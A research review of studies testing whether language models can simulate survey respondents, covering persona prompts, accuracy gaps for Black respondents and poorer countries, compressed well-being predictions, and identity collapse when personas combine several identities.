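Tan and colleagues always gave the model a persona, so their results can't show whether it helped. Taday Morocho, Cima and colleagues (2026), in *Assessing the Reliability of Persona-Conditioned LLMs as Synthetic Survey Respondents*, compared answers to the same questions with and without one. They took 31 questions from the US part of the World Values Survey and simulated each respondent separately, for a total of more than 70,000 pairs of respondent and question. Each persona listed up to eight facts about the respondent, including religion, ethnicity, income and occupation.

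The persona made almost no difference on average. Llama-2-13B, a Meta model from 2023, matched 37.0 percent of individual answers without a persona and 36.6 percent with one. Qwen3-4B, a smaller but newer model from Alibaba, matched 39.1 percent without a persona and 39.8 percent with one. Random guessing would have matched 27.3 percent. Both models are far weaker than current ones, so a persona might still help larger models.

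The results by ethnicity are more revealing.

| Ethnic group | Respondents | Llama-2-13B, no persona | Llama-2-13B, persona | Qwen3-4B, no persona | Qwen3-4B, persona |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Black | 206 | 0.337 | 0.339 | 0.352 | 0.368 |
| Hispanic | about 450 | 0.355 | 0.357 | 0.371 | 0.381 |
| Two or more | 84 | 0.356 | 0.357 | 0.389 | 0.398 |
| White | about 1,500 | 0.380 | 0.373 | 0.403 | 0.407 |

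Both models were least accurate for Black respondents in both conditions. The 206 respondents account for about 6,400 answers, so sampling noise is unlikely to explain the gap of three to five percentage points between Black and white respondents.

The gap existed even without a persona, when the models had no information about who they were simulating. Their default answers must have matched fewer of the answers that Black respondents gave, so this gap could not have reflected a mistaken idea of Black Americans' opinions. Adding the persona narrowed the gap slightly, from 4.3 to 3.4 points for Llama-2-13B and from 5.1 to 3.9 for Qwen3-4B, though none of the changes for individual ethnic groups was statistically significant.

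The models may have matched individual Black respondents less often than white respondents because Black respondents disagreed with one another more on these 31 questions, which would make individuals harder to match. The lower match rate therefore does not prove that the models misjudged the distribution of Black respondents' answers. Comparing the models with each group's most common answers would have distinguished between the two explanations.

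Taday Morocho and colleagues instead emphasise that persona prompts changed accuracy most in the smallest groups. They warn that such prompts may shift errors between groups without changing the average. The changes for religious minorities were uneven. With a persona, Llama-2-13B became more accurate for Buddhists and less accurate for Hindus, while Qwen3-4B did the reverse.

But there were only 27 Buddhists and 14 Hindus, and chance alone would produce the largest changes in the smallest groups. Qwen3-4B's accuracy for Orthodox Christians rose from 0.328 to 0.371, but with 15 respondents and 31 questions, that is only about 20 more correct answers. The only statistically significant change for a religious group was a fall in Llama-2-13B's score for 46 Jewish respondents, on a measure that gives partial credit for near misses. There were 36 comparisons across nine religious groups, two models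 and two measures, and about two would pass the usual 5 percent threshold by chance.

The researchers acknowledge that estimates for small groups vary more and that they ran each prompt only once. Their data are good evidence that the models matched Black respondents less often, but weak evidence that persona prompts make the models less accurate for small religious minorities.

### Errors that change with the topic

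*Machine Bias. How Do Generative Language Models Answer Opinion Polls?*, by Boelaert, Coavoux and colleagues (2025), challenges the idea that models are consistently biased toward the same groups. On each topic, they found that the simulated answers were strongly biased and varied too little, but the bias changed from one topic to the next, apparently at random. They agree with critics that models cannot replace people in opinion research, but argue that social bias is probably the wrong reason to reject the models.

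The lack of variation between simulated groups explains how the favoured group can change. Da Silva and colleagues reproduced the study and found that, on the happiness question, the median distance between groups simulated by Mixtral-8x7B was only 29 percent of the distance between real groups. A model that gives nearly the same answer for every group will be accurate for the groups whose opinions are close to that answer. They report that a group's distance from the model's average answer largely explained the errors in the original study.

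Suppose 35 percent of group A and 60 percent of group B say yes to each of two questions. If the model estimates 30 percent for both groups on the first question, its error is 5 points for A and 30 for B. If it estimates 70 percent for both on the second, its error is 35 points for A and 10 for B. The model appears biased against B on the first question and against A on the second, although it gave both groups the same estimate each time.

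Santurkar and colleagues had seen signs of the same instability, as some models whose answers were generally liberal gave conservative answers about religion. The researchers also found groups that every model represented poorly, so errors that depend on the topic and persistent disadvantages can appear in the same data.

The machine bias study cannot rule out a persistent disadvantage for ethnic or religious minorities, because it used the same groups as da Silva and colleagues, and none of those groups were defined by ethnicity or religion.

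### How both findings can be true

Suppose that a model ignores the persona. On a given question, its answer differs from the national figure by *b* percentage points, and the group's real answer differs from the national figure by *d*. The model's error for the group is then *b* − *d*. If *b* and *d* are unrelated across questions, and *b* averages out to zero, then

average of (*b* − *d*)² = average of *b*² + average of *d*².

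The first term is the same for every group. The second is larger for groups whose opinions are further from the national figure, so those groups have larger errors overall, even though the model's bias is random.

For example, suppose a model's estimates are 20 points above the national figure on half the questions and 20 points below it on the rest. If a group always matches the national figure, the model's error for that group is always 20 points. If a second group is always 15 points above the national figure, the error is 5 points on half the questions and 35 on the others. The model is more accurate for the second group on half the questions, but the square root of its average squared error is 25 points for that group and 20 for the first.

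This effect is larger for minorities because the majority has more influence on the national figure. If two groups make up 75 and 25 percent of a country's population and their opinions differ by 20 points, the national figure is 5 points from the majority's and 15 from the minority's. A minority that mostly agrees with the majority is not affected, which is one reason a small group can score well.

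This explanation fits the US results, where Black respondents had the lowest scores even without a persona. It fits Singapore less well, because Chinese Buddhists are a large group with low scores. The model's errors there may lean consistently towards the opinions of particular groups, such as young people or Protestants. If so, *b* and *d* are related, and a large group whose views differ from the model's usual answers can score lower than a small group whose views resemble them.

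Questions on which Malays and Chinese share a most common answer would help to separate these explanations. A model that ignored the persona would score the same for both groups on those questions, so its lower score for Malays would come entirely from questions on which the groups differ. If the model also scored lower for Malays where the groups agree, the persona prompt itself would be pushing it away from the right answer. The scores that Tan and colleagues published combine both kinds of question. However, the scores for "Malay" and "Malay Muslim" differ more than they would if the model ignored the persona, which is one sign that the persona prompt matters.

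## Differences between countries in worldwide surveys

Worldwide surveys usually interview at least 1,000 people in each country, so they provide a more reliable benchmark for Iraqis or Ethiopians than a national survey does for a small minority. In comparisons with these surveys, models have simulated people in Europe, North America and Australia more accurately than people in the Middle East and sub-Saharan Africa. Most of the evidence comes from models released between 2023 and early 2025, and some of the gap may be due to how researchers measured it.

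### Default answers and country personas

Some studies compare a model's default answers with the answers of people in each country. Others give the model a persona prompt that names the country. Comparing default answers shows whose opinions the model's answers resemble, but not how well the model would simulate people from other countries if prompted to.

Wang (2026) reviews the early evidence in *Silicon sampling answers with country-level assumptions, not individual attitudes*. *Towards Measuring the Representation of Subjective Global Opinions in Language Models* (Durmus et al., 2023) found that default answers were closer to opinion in some countries than in others. Naming a country in the prompt changed the answers but did not make them match opinion there. *Cultural Bias and Cultural Alignment of Large Language Models* (Tao et al., 2024) compared five GPT models' answers with data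 on values in 107 countries and territories. The default answers most resembled those of English-speaking and Protestant European countries. Prompts that named a culture brought the answers closer to the values of most countries, but errors remained.

In *Performance and Biases of Large Language Models in Public Opinion Simulation*, Qu and Wang (2024) simulated answers to an environmental question in six countries and found that they matched real answers more closely in Western, English-speaking and developed countries. One question in six countries is weak evidence for a general claim, but larger studies have since found a similar pattern.

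Recent commercial models' default answers still lean the same way, at least within Europe. In *People Are Not Just Their Countries*, Wightman, Bied and De Bie (2026) asked ten models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7, 47 questions from the European Social Survey, 20 times each and without assigning a persona. They compared each model's most frequent answer with the answers of 50,116 people in 29 European countries and Israel. The models' answers were closer to those of richer people, better educated people and people in more Western countries.

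A respondent's country alone explained about as much of the variation in closeness as 15 social and demographic traits together. Differences in the make-up of national populations could not explain the gaps between countries. Wightman and colleagues dropped the questions that some models refused to answer. Many of these questions were on controversial topics, so the results may not apply to those topics.

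### An audit of 59 countries

*Representational Equality in Cross-country Value Simulation* (2026) reports the broadest test of country personas. Jian, Mou and colleagues used 160 questions that the World Values Survey asked in all 59 countries between 2017 and 2022, on 11 topics such as religion, trust and migration. They divided each country's respondents into cells by pairs of traits from gender, age, education and income, such as Iraqi women aged 18 to 24. They kept cells with more than 10 respondents and made sure the cells were comparable across countries, which left 2,420 cells, or 34 to 47 per country.

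The researchers gave nine open models a persona prompt in English for each cell and took the answers from the probabilities the models assigned to the answer letters. Their accuracy score is 1 minus the Jensen-Shannon divergence between the simulated and real response distributions, so 1 is a perfect match. They averaged the scores within each topic, then across topics, then across the cells in a country, so every cell counts equally, whatever its size. The wording of the persona made little difference, as average accuracy varied by less than 1.3 percent across five formats.

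To measure how evenly a model performs across countries, Jian and colleagues divide the standard deviation of the 59 country scores by their mean:

index = σ / μ.

An index of zero would mean the model simulates every country equally well. The table lists the results, with the best and worst country scores calculated from their published differences and ratios. The number before "B" in a model's name is its size in billions of parameters.

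| Model | Average accuracy | Worst country | Best country | Index |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-4-9B | 0.739 | 0.66 | 0.80 | 0.0486 |
| ChatGLM3-6B | 0.675 | 0.62 | 0.71 | 0.0286 |
| Llama-2-7B | 0.642 | 0.58 | 0.69 | 0.0430 |
| Llama-3-8B | 0.628 | 0.55 | 0.69 | 0.0451 |
| Mistral-7B | 0.627 | 0.56 | 0.66 | 0.0363 |
| Llama-3-70B | 0.623 | 0.57 | 0.70 | 0.0450 |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 0.602 | 0.55 | 0.67 | 0.0546 |
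| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.539 | 0.50 | 0.60 | 0.0446 |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 0.538 | 0.48 | 0.59 | 0.0526 |

Average accuracy ranges from 0.538 to 0.739 and the index from 0.0286 to 0.0546. GLM-4-9B was the most accurate of the nine models but the least even in absolute terms, with a difference of 0.14 between its best and worst countries. Its index is lower than Qwen2.5-72B's only because the index divides by average accuracy, which makes accurate models look more even.

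Evenness is also a poor guide to choosing a model for a badly simulated country. ChatGLM3-6B has the best evenness index, but it scored about 0.62 on its worst country, while GLM-4-9B scored 0.66 on its worst. Because a model could be evenly bad, Jian and colleagues also combine the index with average error into a single score, but this still ranks ChatGLM3-6B first. A researcher who wants to simulate Iraqis needs each model's accuracy for Iraq, which neither the index nor the combined score provides.

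The models simulated people in Australia, North America and Europe more accurately than people in Middle Eastern countries such as Egypt, Jordan and Iraq. Jian and colleagues calculated rank correlations between the models' accuracy for each country and a range of national statistics.

- Accuracy rose with GDP per person for most models, particularly GLM-4-9B.
- It rose with internet use and with scores on the Global Innovation Index, an international ranking of countries' capacity for innovation, for most models.
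- It rose with the quality of government, as measured by the World Bank's governance indicators, for almost all models.
- On the cultural scales of the psychologist Geert Hofstede, most models were more accurate for countries with higher scores for individualism and indulgence. They were less accurate for countries with high "power distance", where people more readily accept unequal power. Correlations with his other scales were generally weaker.

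These statistics are strongly correlated with each other, because rich countries tend to have more internet users, stronger institutions and more individualist cultures. Separate correlations across 59 countries cannot show which of these factors matters. The correlation with internet use is consistent with models having seen too little text from some countries, but so are correlations with almost anything else that accompanies wealth. Jian and colleagues describe the correlations without claiming that they are causal.

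The ranking of countries barely changed when the researchers left out one topic at a time or gave equal weight to each question instead of each topic. The ranking of models by evenness was less stable, with a correlation of only 0.57 between the two weightings.

Jian and colleagues repeated the audit with 270 questions from the International Social Survey Programme, another long-running survey. Accuracy again varied between countries, with indices from 0.031 to 0.053. GLM-4-9B was again the most accurate model, but its accuracy was not the most even across countries. Because this comparison covered only 20 countries, more than half of them in Europe and none in Latin America, it is a much weaker test of whether models are less accurate for poorer countries.

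A model can score lower for one country than for another even when it makes almost the same prediction for both. More than 95 percent of Iraqis in the survey said they trust their family completely, compared with about 60 percent of Americans. GLM-4-9B predicted about 40 percent for both, which was about 20 points too low for Americans and at least 55 points too low for Iraqis.

Across all questions, the model's simulated Iraqis were closer to real Americans than to real Iraqis more than half the time. Jian and colleagues interpret this as a pull towards American opinion. On the family question, however, the model seems to have given a default answer that happened to be less wrong for the United States, since its prediction of 40 percent was further from the Iraqi figure than the American figure was.

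### Life satisfaction in 64 countries

In *Large Language Models Predict Human Well-being*, Pataranutaporn, Powdthavee and colleagues (2025) examined how well models estimate a country's average life satisfaction and identify which people in the country are more satisfied with life. They took 1,000 World Values Survey respondents from each of 64 countries and described each person's country, circumstances and attitudes to four models (GPT-4o mini, Claude 3.5 Haiku, Llama 3.3 70B and Gemma 3 27B). The models then predicted how satisfied each person was with life.

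The researchers compared the language models' predictions with those of a linear regression, a standard statistical model, fitted to 80 percent of the respondents. On the other 20 percent, the regression was wrong by 1.37 points on average. GPT-4o mini and Llama were wrong by 1.57 points, and Gemma, the least accurate, by 1.80. The regression had the advantage of being fitted to answers from the same survey. The example prompt also asks for a number from 0 to 10, while the World Values Survey uses a scale from 1 to 10, which may have added to the language models' errors.

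The researchers compared people with similar income, health, employment and other characteristics to isolate the part of life satisfaction associated with country. In the survey, the remaining differences from the United States ranged from −2.1 to +1.0 points. In the simulations, they were mostly between −0.5 and +0.5 points, and Llama's were only between about −0.2 and +0.2.

People in Mexico, Colombia and Peru were much more satisfied than their circumstances would suggest, but the models placed these countries near or below zero. People in Ethiopia, Iraq and Zimbabwe were the least satisfied, but the models placed them only slightly below average. Claude predicted that people in Ethiopia, Zimbabwe, Nigeria and Kenya would be about as satisfied as comparable Americans, or more so, but they were considerably less satisfied.

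In predicting satisfaction, the models also gave too little weight to income and to how much freedom people feel they have over their lives, and too much to poor health, unemployment and the importance people attach to democracy. All the models except Claude also predicted that education would raise satisfaction strongly, but the real relationship was modest or flat once the researchers accounted for income and other circumstances.

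Satisfaction rises more steeply with income in less developed countries than in highly developed ones. The models predicted nearly the same slope everywhere, so they understated the importance of income in the poorer countries and overstated it in the richer ones.

Pataranutaporn and colleagues then found that errors were larger in poorer countries, partly because the models made larger errors for people with characteristics that are more common there. After accounting for those characteristics, GPT-4o mini, Llama and Gemma still made larger errors in countries with lower incomes and less internet access. Claude's remaining errors had little relation to either.

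Individual countries did not always follow the trend. GPT-4o mini and Llama made their smallest errors in the Netherlands and their largest in Ethiopia, but Gemma made its smallest in Iraq and its largest in Mexico. This pattern would fit Gemma's predictions being too low in general, since low predictions are more accurate for unhappy countries than for happy ones. A small error for Iraq therefore does not prove that a model contains much information about Iraqis.

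Newer models reproduce some social patterns well. Powdthavee (2026), in *Large Language Models Substantially Compress Well-Being Dispersion*, tested six models, including GPT-5.6 Luna and Claude Sonnet 5, on 93,901 respondents in 66 countries and territories. With each step up a ten-step income scale, average satisfaction rose by 0.217 points in the survey and by 0.239 to 0.284 points in the simulations. Newer models may still underweight income, because these figures compare income groups without adjusting for other differences, while the 2025 study compared people who were alike in other respects.

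Powdthavee mainly asked whether models also reproduce how much people within each income group differ. All six models understated these differences. The average standard deviation within income groups was 2.17 points in the survey and 0.86 to 1.64 in the simulations, or 24 to 60 percent lower. But the models largely reproduced which groups varied most. In the survey, the poorest group's standard deviation was about 45 percent above average, and in Claude Sonnet 5's predictions it was 58 percent above Claude's own average. Within countries, poorer groups also tended to vary more, both in the survey and in all six models' simulations, although no model matched the human pattern exactly.

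Some loss of variation is normal when a model gives one best guess per person, because people with identical profiles can differ in satisfaction. If the best possible predictions correlate at 0.4 with people's real answers, the predictions will have only 40 percent of the real answers' standard deviation. The loss becomes an error when researchers use the predictions as a silicon sample, for example to estimate how many people are deeply dissatisfied.

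The same defence does not work for national averages, because differences between people with the same profile largely cancel out across 1,000 respondents. A predictor with good information about a country should get its average right, so the narrow range of country differences in the 2025 study suggests that the models lacked information about many countries or failed to use it. Powdthavee's tests compare income groups rather than the accuracy of national averages, so they do not show whether newer models predict those averages better.

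### What the country's name adds

Wang tested how much of a simulation's success comes from naming the country and how much from describing the person. The study used 42 questions from the latest round of the European Social Survey and 685 respondents from each of 30 countries. Wang simulated the respondents with two small open models from 2024, Qwen 2.5-7B and Llama 3.1-8B, then calculated the correlation between simulated and real national averages across the 30 countries for each question.

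When the persona included only a person's gender, age and birth year, the median correlation for Qwen was −0.03. Adding the country's name raised it to 0.52, and the country's name alone also produced 0.52. A full profile of 20 facts, including education, income and political views, did no better, with a median of 0.44.

The model responded to the particular country named. When Wang replaced each respondent's country with a wrong one, the median correlation with the real country was 0.34 on questions with a normally ordered scale, compared with 0.40 when the profile named no country. The difference is small and only just statistically significant.

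Ranking countries in roughly the right order is much easier than predicting what individuals think. Within countries, the median correlation between simulated and real answers was 0.028 or lower in every version of the main experiment. A regression using five demographic facts reached 0.210, so the profiles contained information that the models did not use well. Wang repeated a run with identical prompts and found that 95 percent of the variation between simulated people in the same country was random.

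The model could simulate a country's averages well without simulating its individuals well. It reproduced Switzerland's pattern of average answers much better than Israel's, with correlations of 0.91 and 0.75 across the 42 questions. But its correlation with individual answers was lower in Switzerland (0.014) than in Israel (0.077).

Some errors that seemed to show a lack of information about countries came from how the prompt presented the answer scale. Qwen ranked the countries backwards on 11 questions. The correlation was lowest, at −0.82, for whether gay men and lesbians should be free to live as they wish. On ten of the 11, the scale ran in the opposite direction to the question, for instance with a low number meaning agreement. The prompt gave only the range, such as 1 to 5, and Qwen apparently used the scale in reverse.

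Wang tested this explanation on 22 questions by stating in words what the two ends of the scale meant. Without these labels, naming the country had made the ranking worse on reversed questions. With them, naming the country improved the ranking on eight of the ten reversed questions in the main comparison and on every question with a normal scale. A researcher who saw only the first result could have concluded that the model was wrong about which countries accept gay people. Jian and colleagues put the answer options in words, so this problem does not explain their results.

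Even when the ranking is right, the averages can be wrong. Qwen's answers were too high on average in all 30 countries, by 0.36 points in Finland and up to 1.40 in Bulgaria. Wang compared the model with a simple regional method, which predicts a country's average from those of the other countries in its region. On a scale from 0 to 1, the error for the median question was 0.056 with the regional method and 0.180 with the model. The regional method was more accurate on 41 of the 42 questions.

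The regional average and Qwen were closer at ranking countries. The regional average had a median correlation of 0.55, compared with 0.52 for Qwen when the persona gave only the country. Taking GDP per person into account raised the regional average's correlation to 0.62. But a regional average is available only where neighbouring countries have been surveyed, as they have throughout Europe.

The European results do not show a strong divide between rich and poor countries. With every question rescaled to run from 0 to 1, the average error in Wang's simulations ranged only from 0.16 to 0.22 between countries, and several Western European countries had larger errors than most. When countries were ranked by the correlation across questions, Finland came first and Bulgaria last. The choice of measure therefore affects which European countries look well simulated, and the evidence for a gap between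 rich and poor countries comes mainly from comparisons that extend beyond Europe.

### Other explanations for the gap

Small cells could make poorly surveyed countries look harder to simulate. Jian and colleagues kept cells with as few as 11 respondents and did not test how much noise this added. For a perfect simulation, the expected Jensen-Shannon divergence is approximately

(*k* − 1) / (8*n* ln 2),

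where *k* is the number of answer options and *n* the number of respondents. With four options, this gives a noise floor of about 0.049 for 11 people and 0.009 for 60.

Noise can create a gap between countries only if it is larger in some than in others. The survey interviewed 1,200 people in Iraq and 2,596 in the United States, so a cell of 60 Iraqis corresponds to one of about 130 Americans. The noise floor for 130 people is 0.004, only 0.005 lower than for 60. Questions with ten options have about three times as much noise, but the best and worst countries differ by 0.10 to 0.14, depending on the model. Small cells therefore probably explain little of the gap, although they make the scores for individual cells unreliable.

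Another possibility is that some countries' answers are easier to match. Jian and colleagues checked whether models did worse in countries where demographic groups differ more from one another, but found no consistent relationship. Across the nine models, the correlation between these differences and accuracy had a median of 0.13 and ranged from −0.40 to 0.23.

That check measures whether young and old Iraqis, for example, give different answers, but not whether Iraqis as a whole are nearly unanimous. Near-unanimity can make a country harder to simulate, as on the question about trusting one's family, or easier if the model favours the popular answer. The life satisfaction study has a similar problem, because all four models made their largest errors for people who rated their satisfaction at 4 or below. Countries with many such people would have larger errors even if the models treated every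 country alike.

Jian and colleagues did not report a baseline that gave all 59 countries the same worldwide average answer. If such a baseline also did worst in Egypt, Jordan and Iraq, much of the gap would reflect how unusual those countries' answers are. Even then, the gap would matter to anyone simulating Iraqis, because a persona prompt is supposed to capture what is distinctive about them.

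Letter probabilities may also have exaggerated the gap. Jian and colleagues checked them against 100 sampled replies per prompt and found that the two methods agreed closely. But sampling single letters has the same distortions, so this check could not detect them. The distortions can be severe when a model is overconfident. When asked to choose between freedom and security as a Jordanian, Qwen2.5-72B gave freedom a probability of 100 percent. In the survey, 90 percent of Jordanians chose security, while 70 percent of Americans chose freedom. When a model gives one answer all the probability, its error is largest in countries where most people choose the other.

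English prompts explain some of the errors, but probably not all. In a comparison of 27 countries, Jian and colleagues also tried prompts in Chinese, Arabic and Spanish. These generally raised accuracy, but they made performance less even across countries for four of the eight models. The researchers did not try African languages such as Amharic or Hausa, so the test provides little evidence about countries such as Ethiopia and Nigeria.

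The hardest objection to answer is that the models are old. The nine models in the 59-country audit date from 2023 and 2024, and the four in the life satisfaction study are also well behind current ones. Size alone did not help much in the audit. Llama-3-70B was no more accurate than Llama-3-8B, and Qwen2.5-72B was more accurate than Qwen2.5-7B but had a larger difference between its best and worst countries. But comparing these older models can't show what newer training methods have changed.

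The studies of newer models leave this question open. Wightman and colleagues found that recent commercial models still favour richer and more Western Europeans, but only in their default answers. Powdthavee gave newer models detailed personas from around the world, but tested whether they reproduced differences between income groups rather than between countries. Repeating the 59-country audit with current models would show how much of the gap remains, if the models were asked to state percentages instead of having their answers inferred from the probabilities they assign to each answer letter.

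## Personas that combine several identities

Identity collapse occurs when a model answers a persona prompt that states several identities as if it stated only one. For example, a model told to answer as a Black Republican might give the same answers it would give for any Republican, ignoring the person's race. Rennard and Xypolopoulos found strong signs of identity collapse in all eight models they tested, although it was not the main reason the simulated answers were inaccurate.

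Kimberlé Crenshaw, a US legal scholar, introduced the idea of intersectionality in 1989 when writing about how antidiscrimination law treated Black women. She described the intersectional experience as "greater than the sum of racism and sexism". Rahul, Jalihal and colleagues (2026) turned that phrase into a statistical test in *LLM GerryMandering*. A company that hires white women for its offices and Black men for its factory, for example, can shut out Black women without appearing to discriminate against women or against Black people. A survey might show that Black women worry more than others about finding work, but their answers to a closed question would not reveal the company's part in this or what it was like to be turned away. Studies of simulated survey answers test only whether combined identities affect opinions in a simulation as they do among real people.

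### How opinions combine among real people

Rennard and Xypolopoulos used 15 waves of Pew's American Trends Panel from 2017 to 2021, with 67 to 128 closed questions each. They described respondents by age, gender, race, income, education, party and religion. They then calculated the real distribution of answers for every group of at least 20 people who shared one, two or three identities. This gave them 31 single identities, 405 pairs and 1,355 combinations of three.

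Among these respondents, the differences in opinion associated with each identity roughly added up. Suppose 40 percent of all adults agree with a statement, compared with 55 percent of Black adults and 30 percent of Republicans. Black adults are 15 points above the national figure and Republicans are 10 points below it, so adding both differences to the national figure predicts that 40 + 15 − 10 = 45 percent of Black Republicans agree. A model that used only party would predict 30 percent.

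Real pairs were also about as far from national opinion as the two separate shifts predicted. Groups still became more distinctive as identities were added, because each identity adds its own shift, and shifts that don't cancel out move a group further from the average. After correction for sampling noise, the average squared distance from national opinion was 0.0082 for one identity, 0.0147 for two and 0.0204 for three. The squared distance for three identities was 2.5 times that for one, which makes the ordinary distance about 1.6 times as large.

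The evidence for addition comes from pairs of identities with at least 100 respondents, so it provides little information about the rarest groups. That threshold excludes Black Republicans in a wave that has only thirty of them. People who belong to a party that most of their ethnic group rejects may be unusual in ways that addition would not predict.

### Tracing identities through a model's errors

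Rennard and Xypolopoulos prompted each model to act as an expert demographic researcher and divide 1,000 hypothetical people who fit the description among the answer options. They collected 21.1 million simulated distributions, including those from follow-up experiments. They ran GPT-5.5 and Claude Sonnet 5, the newest of the eight models, on only two of the 15 waves, one about crime and personal worries and the other about science.

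In the example above, comparing the model's figure for Black Republicans with 45 and 30 would not reliably show which identity it used, because the model may already be wrong about Black adults and about Republicans. The researchers used those errors instead. If a model misjudges each identity differently, its error for a combined persona shows which identities it drew on.

Here is an invented example with three answer options. Each number is the simulated share minus the real share, in percentage points.

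| | Option A | Option B | Option C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Error for "Black" | +10 | −10 | 0 |
| Error for "Republican" | +10 | 0 | −10 |
| Sum of the two errors | +20 | −10 | −10 |
| Error for "Black Republican" | +9 | −8 | −1 |

The researchers compared these rows by cosine similarity, which is 1 when two sets of errors point in the same direction, 0 when they are unrelated and −1 when they are opposite. In the example, the error for Black Republicans has a similarity of 0.99 with the error for "Black", 0.59 with the error for "Republican" and 0.91 with the sum of the two. This counts as a collapse onto race because the similarity with "Black" alone is higher than the similarity with the sum. Cosine similarity ignores the size of the errors, so a model that used both identities at half strength would still match the sum.

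For every pair and question, Rennard and Xypolopoulos therefore compared

cos(*e*_AB, *e*_A + *e*_B) with the larger of cos(*e*_AB, *e*_A) and cos(*e*_AB, *e*_B),

where *e*_AB is the error for the pair and *e*_A and *e*_B are the errors for the single identities. Depending on the model, the better single identity won in 75.3 to 81.2 percent of these contests. It won 78.4 percent for GPT-4o-mini, 79.1 percent for GPT-5.5 and 77.8 percent for Claude Sonnet 5.

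### What a score of 78 percent means

These percentages are hard to interpret on their own because the comparison favours the single identities, since only one of the two has to beat the sum. The margins are also small. The sum had a median similarity of 0.94 with the pair's error and the better single identity had 0.96, so random variation in the model's answers can easily change which is closer. Even the error for a random identity that was not in the prompt had a median similarity of 0.84, because a model makes many of the same errors whatever the persona.

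To find out what the contest would show in a known case, the researchers built artificial pair errors from GPT-4o-mini's real single-identity errors. In one set they added the two errors, and in the other they kept only the larger. They then added realistic random variation, which they had measured by running one wave four times. The single identity won 40.3 percent of contests when addition was true and 84.3 percent when collapse was true. On a scale from 0 for addition to 1 for collapse, GPT-4o-mini's result is

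(78.4 − 40.3) / (84.3 − 40.3) = 0.87.

When the researchers used each model's own random variation to set the scale, the eight models scored between 0.83 and 0.95.

A model that gave most of the weight to one identity and a little to the other would also score near 1, so a score of 0.87 does not mean that 87 percent of personas lost an identity completely.

The models' errors about the average American were 0.8 to 1.0 times as large as their errors about pairs of identities. Adding two single-identity errors counts this general error, which the models make for everyone, twice, while the pair's error includes it only once. Rennard and Xypolopoulos repeated the comparison after subtracting the extra copy, and the scores ranged from 0.80 to 0.95, which still supports collapse.

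Their related claim of a fixed "identity budget" is less secure. They expressed each pair's error as a weighted sum of the two single-identity errors, and the weights added up to about 1 in every model. For real people, the weights added up to 1.83, close to full weight on both identities, but that calculation used differences from national opinion instead of errors. If the general error makes up most of each single-identity error, the weights will add up to about 1 even for a model that combines identities perfectly. The weights also added up to about 1 where GPT-4o-mini's two errors had little in common, which partly answers this objection.

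A fairer comparison measures how far both people's and the model's answers differ from national opinion, which for the model means its answers for an average American. Among pairs of identities with at least 100 real respondents, adding the two identities' differences predicted the combined group's answers better than either identity alone in 44.4 percent of cases for people and 9.3 percent for GPT-4o-mini. If the differences added perfectly, the sum would still have been the better predictor in only 49.3 percent of cases for people, because of sampling noise in the survey, and 29.7 percent for GPT-4o-mini, because its answers contain more random variation. The sum therefore achieved 90 percent of the attainable score for people and 31 percent for GPT-4o-mini.

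### Three identities and different prompts

A third identity had even less influence. The sum of all three errors was the best match for the persona's error in 7.8 to 10.0 percent of contests. That share would have been 67.2 percent under perfect addition and 6.6 percent under complete collapse. The errors for two of the three identities matched best in 52 to 66 percent of contests, and the error for a single identity matched best in about a third. A model asked to answer as a young Hispanic woman would therefore usually give answers that reflect one or two of those facts.

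Rennard and Xypolopoulos tried several ways to make models use everything in the prompt. When they asked for one simulated person at a time, or read the probabilities of the answer letters, the single identity's share of wins stayed between 75.3 and 83.4 percent in the five models they tested. Rewording the task changed that share by at most about two percentage points in Gemma-2-9B, a small Google model, and Claude Haiku 4.5.

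More direct instructions did not help. On the same contest, GPT-4o-mini scored 79.4 percent with the standard prompt, 79.5 percent when told explicitly to combine both identities, and 79.0 percent when told to reason step by step. Claude Haiku 4.5 got worse, as its score rose from 79.7 percent with the standard prompt to 83.1 percent with the first instruction and 85.5 percent with the second.

The order of the identities did not explain this either. When the researchers reversed the order, Claude Haiku 4.5 kept the same identity in 88 percent of cases and Gemma-2-9B in 76 percent.

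The tests of wording, instructions and order covered only one or two waves and included neither of the two newest models. The personas were also bare lists of demographic facts, and Rennard and Xypolopoulos acknowledge that a life story or an interview might help a model combine identities better.

### Which identities disappear

Collapse would do less harm if models kept the more informative identity, which the researchers defined as the one whose real members were further from national opinion on the question. Models kept it in 53.3 to 57.9 percent of collapsed pairs, compared with the 50.4 to 52.2 percent expected by chance.

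Across the five models with full coverage, gender survived 12.5 percentage points more often than it should have by this standard, while race survived 9.5 points less often and religion 5.0 points less often. The shortfall for race appeared on all 15 topics and was 11.4 points in the wave about racial issues. Post-training does not seem to be the cause, since two open models had most of the shortfall before it.

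The newest models showed the same tendency. On the two waves they were tested on, the shortfall for race was 6.2 points in GPT-5.5 and 8.0 in Claude Sonnet 5, compared with 7.3 in the older models.

For GPT-4o-mini, the researchers also broke the results down by race and religion.

| Identity in the persona | How often the model kept it, compared with how often it was the more distinctive one (percentage points) |
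|---|---|
| White | +16.3 |
| Protestant | +6.4 |
| Catholic | +3.9 |
| Black | −19.0 |
| Asian | −19.0 |
| Mixed-race | −19.3 |
| Atheist | −20.7 |
| Hispanic | −22.3 |
| Jewish | −23.0 |

A model that chose between identities at random would produce a pattern similar to the one in the table, so the table does not show that the model specifically avoids minority identities. White people make up most of the US population, so their answers must be close to the national figure and "White" is seldom the more distinctive identity in a pair. If "White" were the more distinctive identity 34 percent of the time and "Black" 69 percent of the time, a model that kept each of them half the time would score +16 and −19. The overall results fit this explanation fairly well. Models kept nearly every type of identity between 43 and 53 percent of the time, while the rates justified by the survey ranged from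 22 to 78 percent.

Sampling noise probably makes the figures for the smallest groups look worse. The researchers used the observed distance from national opinion to decide which identity was more distinctive, and noise exaggerates that distance most for small groups. A wave of 5,000 people would include around 100 Jewish respondents. With a group that size, noise alone would produce a distance of about 0.07 on a question with four equally popular options, while the average observed distance for religious groups was only 0.088. Noise should matter much less for Black and Hispanic respondents, since there are several times as many of them.

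Another test avoids both problems by comparing the combined persona's answers with those of single-identity personas instead of with the survey. By chance, each type of identity would be the closer match about 50 percent of the time. Age was the closer match in 63 percent of its pairings, race in 39 percent and religion in 35 percent. When race was paired with party, party was the closer match 73 percent of the time, so a simulated Black Republican would usually answer more like a Republican in general than like a Black American in general.

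Party may have more influence in combined personas partly because models react so strongly to it even on its own. When the prompt stated only one identity, party shifted GPT-4o-mini's answers by 0.130 on average and race by 0.080. Among real respondents, party shifted answers by 0.071 and race by 0.080. Even if the model added its two shifts correctly, the combined shift would resemble the party shift more than the race shift. Race would still have too little influence relative to party, but because the model exaggerates party differences, not because it drops race.

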